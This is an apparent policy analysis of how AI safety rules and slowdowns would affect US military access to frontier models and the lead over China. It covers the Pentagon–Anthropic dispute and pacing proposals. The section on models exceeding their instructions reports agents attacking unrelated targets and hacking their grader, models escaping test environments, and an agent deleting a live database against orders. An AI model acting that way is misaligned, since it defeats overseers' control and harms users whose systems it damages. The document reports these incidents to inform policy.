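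The Pentagon's adoption of civilian chatbots has been uneven since January. That month, Hegseth announced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, would come to Pentagon networks. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Both joined the portal only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), more than seven months after the Grok announcement and about eight weeks after OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to arrive. The Pentagon had spent months on security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

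Yet *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* cited an unnamed official in August who said the Pentagon had integrated a version of a recent Gemini model within four days of Google putting it on sale. The difference is easier to understand given that Gemini had been on the portal since the portal's launch, so Google was updating a product the Pentagon already used, while OpenAI and Musk's company were trying to get in. The official was answering critics who thought the Pentagon too slow, and the report does not say how many people got the new model or on which networks. Four days is therefore probably close to the Pentagon's best rather than its usual pace.

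Adoption also depends on data as well as access. An officer may have the newest model but be unable to give it the right data. In January Hegseth complained in a speech that too much of the Pentagon's data was "stranded" in separate programmes and databases (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A model delivered in four days can still be of little use for a year if the work depends on such data.

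### A six-week delay worked through

Suppose a company plans to release a model in week 0, and a new safety rule moves the release to week 6. The table shows when the armed forces would start using the model under different arrangements.

| How the military gets the model | In use without the rule | In use with the rule | Military delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration starts at release and takes 1 week | Week 1 | Week 7 | 6 weeks |
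| Integration starts at release and takes 100 weeks | Week 100 | Week 106 | 6 weeks |
| Accreditation runs in parallel and ends in week 4 | Week 4 | Week 6 | 2 weeks |
| Accreditation runs in parallel and ends in week 10 | Week 10 | Week 10 | None |
| The military gets the model 2 weeks before the planned release | 2 weeks before week 0 | 2 weeks before week 0 | None |

If the armed forces start integrating a civilian AI system only when it is released, delaying the release delays their use of it by the same amount, however slowly they integrate it. The delay may matter less to an army that is already two years behind.

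Fixed schedules don't reduce the average delay either. Suppose a command installs new software once every 13 weeks. A model that is six weeks late will often still make the same installation date, so the command loses nothing. But if the model misses that date, the command has to wait another 13 weeks. The chance of missing it is 6 in 13, so the average delay is again six weeks.

A civilian delay does not postpone military use when something else would have held up the model anyway. If accreditation runs in parallel with the release process, the military can start using the model once it has been both released and accredited. ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil probably worked this way. OpenAI already had models on sale while the Pentagon tested the service, so a six-week delay to one of them in the spring would probably not have changed the arrival date of 31 August, though it might have changed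 which version the Pentagon got that day.

This protection shrinks as the Pentagon speeds up accreditation. If it cuts accreditation from ten weeks to four, it gets the model in week 6 instead of week 10, but the six-week rule now holds the model up by two weeks. Hegseth's 30-day target would expose more of the Pentagon's AI to such delays. The target also counts from public release, so a supplier could meet it and still pass the full civilian delay on to the Pentagon.

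Early government access to a model keeps a delay in its public release from reaching the armed forces. Anthropic briefed officials from several agencies on Mythos before it let anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. The NSA was using Mythos while Anthropic kept it off general sale. A law that delays public release can allow such early access. The SAFE AI Act's proposed tests before internal use might prevent it, unless the government exempted military users or tested the model with them.

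Early access protects the armed forces from rules on release but hardly at all from rules on training. If a developer finishes training six weeks late, it has no model to hand over early, and testing can't start. Only preparation that doesn't depend on the particular model, such as clearing the company or building a secure data centre, can continue in the meantime. Parallel accreditation therefore helps with training delays only when that preparation would have finished after the model anyway.

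The Pentagon uses all of these arrangements. Updates to products already on GenAI.mil seem to start at release and take days, so nearly all of a civilian delay would reach those users. New suppliers face months of testing, which would absorb a short delay. The agencies that work with Mythos have had access before the public. The bottleneck argument therefore holds for only some of the Pentagon's purchases, and it is weakest for the routine updates that most users depend on.

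### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon has lost a leading AI supplier twice in eight years, each time after a dispute over how it might use the technology. In April 2017 it set up Project Maven to find objects automatically in the huge amount of video its drones recorded. Google joined as a subcontractor later that year. The work was worth about $9 million at first, though internal emails suggested Google hoped for much more.

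More than 3,000 Google employees argued in a 2018 letter that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew its Project Maven contract when it ended the next year. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Robert Work, who had started Maven as deputy defence secretary, objected that the technology could also save soldiers' lives.

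Maven continued without Google. The Pentagon already had other contractors on the project, and Palantir took on a large part of the work. The software grew from a tool for labelling video into a system for choosing targets. Researchers at CSET reported in 2024 that an Army unit using it could do with about 20 people what had taken a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the Iraq war.

Google was fairly easy to replace because Maven needed specialised image recognition, which several firms could supply. Google's main AI software was also open source, so the Pentagon could keep using it after the company left. Nobody knows whether Maven would have improved faster if Google had stayed. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. A firm's refusal can therefore be temporary, but Google's still lasted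 about seven years.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The second dispute involved Anthropic, a much more important supplier. By the summer of 2025, the company had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and its model was in use on classified networks. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control.

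When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law did not foresee. He said Anthropic did not want to second-guess military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

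The Pentagon's main reason was control. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he understood the concerns, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later made the security case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, citing a December meeting at which, by his account, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to exceed a limit.

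That would be a serious problem in the middle of a battle. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operations, and Michael did not name any operation that the company had stopped. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

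Hegseth had given Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar or limit the use of its products in defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to provide goods it considers essential. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential.

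Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including civilian business. He formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

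### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond. She stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier but may not impose such broad penalties without a legal basis.

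Lin also rejected the fear of sabotage on technical grounds. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

In April the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. It refused to suspend the designation during the case because the judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges saw Claude's unpredictability as a risk in itself. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

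On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a national-security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It also found no violation of the Constitution, so the two courts disagree about the Constitution and not only about the wording of two statutes.

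Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that the decision would threaten every defence contractor because the government could punish any company that fell out of favour. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

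Neither ruling measures what the armed forces lost. The Washington court deferred to the Pentagon's judgement about risk, and Lin examined whether the government had acted lawfully. But the 17 officials' argument is relevant to military capability. If AI companies think they could lose all their business with the government and its contractors over a disagreement about terms, some may avoid defence work, and the Pentagon would then have fewer suppliers.

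### What the Pentagon could replace

The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic within about six months. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). An order in early March had allowed 180 days for the move, until the start of September, so the last tenth was running a few weeks late.

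This is good evidence that the Pentagon can replace a frontier supplier when others have similar models. Its May agreements with eight AI firms, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also records, made switching easier. In June Trump told national-security agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors and ensure that no company could disable or change a system in military use without permission.

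The 90% figure has limits. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the break did little harm. The figure also measures how much work moved, not how well the new models do it. Nobody has published, for example, how many targets Maven could process each day after it lost Claude. Easy tasks usually move first, so the remaining tenth may have been the hardest to move.

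The NSA's use of Mythos is the clearest sign that other models were not full substitutes. The agency kept its access despite the ban, and one recently departed official said that shutting Mythos down would have been "unilateral disarmament". That may be an exaggeration, but the government made an exception for a company it had called a threat to national security, which suggests that it saw no equally good model at the time.

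Switching also caused disruption that can't be measured by a percentage. Engineers had to connect new models to old systems and test them again, and contractors received orders to remove Anthropic's products, though the Air Force then put those orders on hold. The Pentagon caused most of this disruption itself. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude for every use except the two it prohibited, and the Pentagon has not publicly identified a mission it had to abandon because of those limits.

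### Losing one firm and slowing them all

In *A retired general's warning* (2026), Robert Dees, a retired general, used the dispute to argue more broadly that the Pentagon rents AI it does not control, which gives a few private companies a veto over how it fights. He wanted the government to invest in open models it could inspect, adapt and run without anyone's permission.

Open models would protect the armed forces from a company that refuses to sell, since the Pentagon could keep running a model it already had. They would give much less protection from a rule that slowed every American developer, because the next open model would also be delayed unless the government trained it under an exemption and paid for the training.

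The Maven and Anthropic cases are both limited as evidence about regulation because the Pentagon could turn to the rest of the industry, which kept improving. If the Pentagon lost a supplier that was three months ahead of the next best, it would fall back three months and also have to pay for the switch. A rule that delayed every supplier by three months would also give the Pentagon its models three months late, but it wouldn't have to switch suppliers.

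Losing one supplier in a dispute sets the armed forces back by about that company's lead over its competitors, however long the dispute lasts. A pause that stops every company could set them back by as long as it lasts, so a one-year pause could mean a full year of lost progress, which contracts with other American firms would not make up. A six-week test for every new model would set the Pentagon back less than losing a supplier with a three-month lead, a loss it chose to risk in February 2026.

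## Security, reliability and the lead over China

An army gains from getting a model six weeks earlier only if the model does what its users tell it to and a rival doesn't soon have a similar one. People who want slower development doubt that either condition holds. They argue that models developed in a hurry are unreliable and poorly guarded, which itself harms the military. They also argue that Chinese laboratories follow American work closely enough to slow down when American laboratories do.

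### Models that exceed their instructions

The failure that most alarmed Amodei in 2026 involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of a rival company, but he adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic.

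Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), describe several cases in which unreleased models broke out of closed test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Commercial products have had more ordinary failures. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

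AI agents that exceed their instructions are a particular problem for armed forces. A cyber unit may have authority to enter one network but not the next. If its agent moves on to a neutral country's power grid, the unit has attacked a country its government did not choose to fight. Long tasks add to the risk. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent.

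These failures happened in testing or commercial use, so they are evidence of a hazard but don't measure any military loss. They still weaken the assumption that every month of delay deprives the armed forces of a month of useful capability.

### What military testers require

A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires autonomous weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat them. The weapons must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask a human operator. The law also requires major weapons to be tested in conditions close to combat before full production. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees those tests from 94 people to 46.

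A chatbot that the Pentagon rents doesn't normally go through that process. It has to pass a security review before it joins a military network, but such reviews focus much more on whether the software endangers the network than on whether its answers are right. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026), the Center for American Progress asked Congress to add safety and legal protections to the defence act for fiscal 2027.

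Civilian safety rules could supply part of what is missing. Whether a model deceives its users or breaks out of a test environment depends largely on the underlying model, which soldiers and civilians share. Another shared concern is agent security, broadly whether an outsider can hijack an agent, which CAISI covered in a separate part of its July assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. If a civilian evaluator tested for such things before release, the Pentagon could have the results on the first day. If that saved the Pentagon two weeks of its own testing, a six-week civilian review would delay military use by four weeks.

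Other civilian tests would help the Pentagon very little. A regulator may want proof that a public model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but a military cyber unit wants that help, and the Pentagon's version of Claude could not block requests anyway. Civilian evaluators are also unlikely to test how well a model works with jammed radios or forged sensor data, so military testers would still have to do most of their own work.

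### Theft of model weights

The weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives, so one theft could give a rival the product of a very expensive training run. In 2024, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that protecting them from the most capable states would take much more investment.

There is less public evidence of actual theft. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023 after Meta had sent them to outside researchers. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while secretly working with Chinese companies. Neither case involved a state breaking into a laboratory and taking a frontier model.

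A duty to protect model weights, like the one in the EU's AI Act, directly addresses the risk of theft. Delaying a model's release doesn't protect its weights, because they are on the company's computers whether or not the model is on sale. Slower development would help only if companies used the time to improve their security.

### Distillation by Chinese firms

The evidence on distillation is much stronger. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has the account records, though it also has a commercial interest in stopping these developers.

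Elbaum considers distillation a major reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. To show how cheap it can be, he cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent $600 on training a model, compared with $82,000 for Meta's Llama. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team started from Llama and used answers from an OpenAI model to teach it to follow instructions. The $600 therefore came on top of the $82,000. Distillation can be a cheap way to add skills to a capable model, but a developer still needs a capable model to start from.

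Companies can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, limiting bulk use and blocking suspicious accounts, and a law could require all three. Elbaum would go further, placing Pentagon liaisons inside AI companies to spot important new capabilities early and then giving the military exclusive access for a time before public release. If a rival needs four months to copy a model after its release, a two-month exclusive period gives the Pentagon a six-month advantage instead of four. Delaying public access and the company's revenue by two months would constrain civilian AI, but the aim is to strengthen the armed forces.

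### Hostile states' use of American models

Rivals can also use American models. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises a disclosure Anthropic made on 10 September. Anthropic said that foreign actors, some based in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. Google reported that actors linked to those countries and North Korea had tried to use Gemini for similar purposes.

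In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or overstated what it had found, so unreliability hampered the attackers too.

Customer checks and monitoring would reduce this misuse, and a duty to report incidents would help companies recognise attackers that other companies have encountered. Delaying a model's release would only postpone the misuse. All these measures become less useful as open models improve, because a group that loses access to Claude can download a Chinese model and run it without monitoring.

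### Measuring the lead in months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about 8 months behind the frontier. It ran American and Chinese models on benchmarks in five domains and used the results to give each model one ability score, much as examiners compare candidates who sat different papers. An extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, raising a 50% chance to 75%. CAISI then plotted each country's best public models by date and measured the lag as the number of months between the two countries reaching the same score.

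Epoch AI also compares dates, using a single index that combines many benchmarks. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Sacks's June estimate of six to nine months falls within that range. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

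The gap looks much smaller when expressed as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at 10 to 15% on average over the previous twelve months, 9% in May and 6% in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but Elbaum cites a similar figure, 2.7%, from the Arena leaderboard.

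| Source of estimate | Date in 2026 | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| CAISI | April | About 8 months |
| Sacks, in Moriarty | June | 6 to 9 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June | 6% |
| China Daily | October | About 3% |
| Ahmed | November | Up to 9 months |

Both kinds of figure can be right. On CAISI's scale, a model that solves 75% of tasks is 200 points behind one that solves 90%, and a model that solves 97% is about 200 points behind one that solves 99%. The difference in ability is the same, but the gap in scores shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2 because the test is too easy for the second pair.

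Measuring the lead in months also has a weakness, because the result depends on how fast the leader is improving. A 400-point gap is an eight-month lead if American models gain 50 points a month, but a four-month lead if they gain 100. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, so the same number of months may describe a different gap in ability in a November estimate than in one from the spring.

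CAISI's figure also covers only publicly released models, so a rule that delayed public release would reduce the measured lead even if the NSA already had the new model. And an overall figure may be wrong for a particular military task. When NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, first assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, it estimated the model's cyber ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks. With so few tasks, a model that solved about half of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 65%.

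### What a slowdown does to the lead

Suppose a slowdown costs the United States *d* months of progress, and a share *f* of it passes to China because Chinese laboratories follow American work. Then:

new lead = old lead − *d* × (1 − *f*)

As an illustration, take a six-month lead and a loss of three months.

| Share passed to China (*f*) | New lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 4.5 months |
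| 1 | 6 months |

*f* could even be negative, if an American slowdown encouraged China to invest more or drew researchers there.

*d* can differ greatly from the length of the delay a rule imposes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled several measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The most important was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much better model to develop the next one. If it applied to every small improvement from January 2027, he estimates that AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day waiting period would delay such AI by about four weeks. If one large training run were delayed by six weeks, the Pentagon would get that model about six weeks late, but AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive only two or three days later,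 because research would continue in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly underestimates this shorter delay.

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. If they are roughly right and the lead is 8 months, the longer waiting period would reduce it to 3 to 4.5 months if *f* is zero, or 5.5 to 6.25 months if *f* is one half. The 14-day period would leave at least 7 months.

### How much of a slowdown would pass to China?

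Nobody has measured *f*. The analysis summarised by ChinaTechNews compares the United States to a speedboat pulling a water-skier, who has to slow when the boat does. This corresponds to *f* = 1, which is probably too simple.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes China's reliance on distillation to its shortage of computing power. The same analysis puts China's computing power at about a tenth of America's. At the rate of growth in computing power that Epoch AI estimated, a tenfold shortage would by itself put China about 18 months behind, but CAISI estimated that China was eight months behind. Distillation is one possible explanation for the difference, and more efficient methods could also explain part of it. Chinese laboratories have published enough original work on efficiency to make an *f* of 1 hard to believe. The 18-month figure is crude, because a country's total computing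 power is not the same as the amount used in its largest training run.

The distillation crackdown that Ahmed mentions could provide better evidence. If Chinese models fall further behind once they lose access to American ones, *f* is probably well above zero. But chip controls have tightened at the same time, so they could also explain a wider gap.

A Chinese laboratory that is six months behind can spend those six months learning from American models already on sale. If American companies stopped for six months, the laboratory could catch up by the end of the pause, even with *f* at 1. The American lead would return only after American companies had resumed work and released something new. Until then, America's military position relative to China's would be worse than the formula suggests.

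Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make a later slowdown reduce that lead by more. In May 2026 Anthropic asked policymakers to disrupt distillation and tighten controls on computing power, to give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. If this succeeded, Chinese laboratories would depend less on American work, so less of any later American slowdown would pass to them. Suppose a crackdown raised the lead from six months to eight but cut *f*, the share of a slowdown that passes to Chinese laboratories, from 0.5 to 0.1. A three-month loss would then leave a lead of 5.3 months, compared with 4.5 without the crackdown. The crackdown would still be worthwhile in this example, but the slowdown would reduce its benefit from two months to 0.8.

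### The September 2026 dispute

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that a few days before Amodei's call for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.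 Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the plan need not involve halting training or giving up the American lead.

The strongest reaction concerned China. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Qi reports that Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they built but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Huang, who then ran Nvidia, gave advice opposite to Amodei's at a conference in San Francisco: "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)). Leavy (2026) stated the objection in the title of an article, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

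The objection is strong against a long pause by one country. If the United States had an eight-month lead, a pause that set US progress back twelve months would leave it behind unless the pause also slowed China by more than four months. The objection is much weaker against the measures Anthropic has adopted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), Amodei called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a law that would include the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. If only Anthropic waits, other American companies could keep most of the lead, though Anthropic might lose business to them.

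In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) defends the distinction between a pause and a slower pace. He thinks a country that pauses may have to resume from a worse position, while one that controls its pace can speed up or slow down as conditions change. But he also says nobody has settled what "pacing" would mean in practice, so opponents can attack the harshest version while supporters promise the benefits of the mildest.

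People also disagreed about how much the lead matters. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that American military leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier" (Chhabra 2025). In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. Military power also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics.

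### A paced agreement with China

An agreement could make both countries slow down even if Chinese laboratories copied nothing. The Center for American Progress urged officials to use a US–China dialogue on AI in September to share their fears of losing control of models and start discussing a slower pace. It did not expect the first meeting to produce a treaty. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

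Neither government welcomed the idea of a slowdown. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the US needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026)). In Chinese state media, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the US companies whose executives called for a slowdown wanted to protect their market dominance, and pointed out that they were still buying computing power and preparing new models.

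But China has not rejected international rules. On 23 September its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" for AI. Around the time of Xi's state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help officials tell an accident from an attack, and it would not slow AI development in either country.

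Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If so, equal delays would not be enough, because they would preserve the American lead. The United States would have to offer China something else, and Goldstein and Salib recommend that it also be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress if there is no deal. The threat depends on effective American controls, and it could convince Beijing that it needs its own chips sooner.

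Each side would also need to check that the other was complying. Without reliable checks, a country that kept its promise could lose ground to one that did not for as long as the slowdown lasted. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) explains why a unilateral slowdown fails as a strategy and reviews methods for verifying a joint one.

Lifland wants to try anyway, by pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. He prefers this to Amodei's approach because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead.
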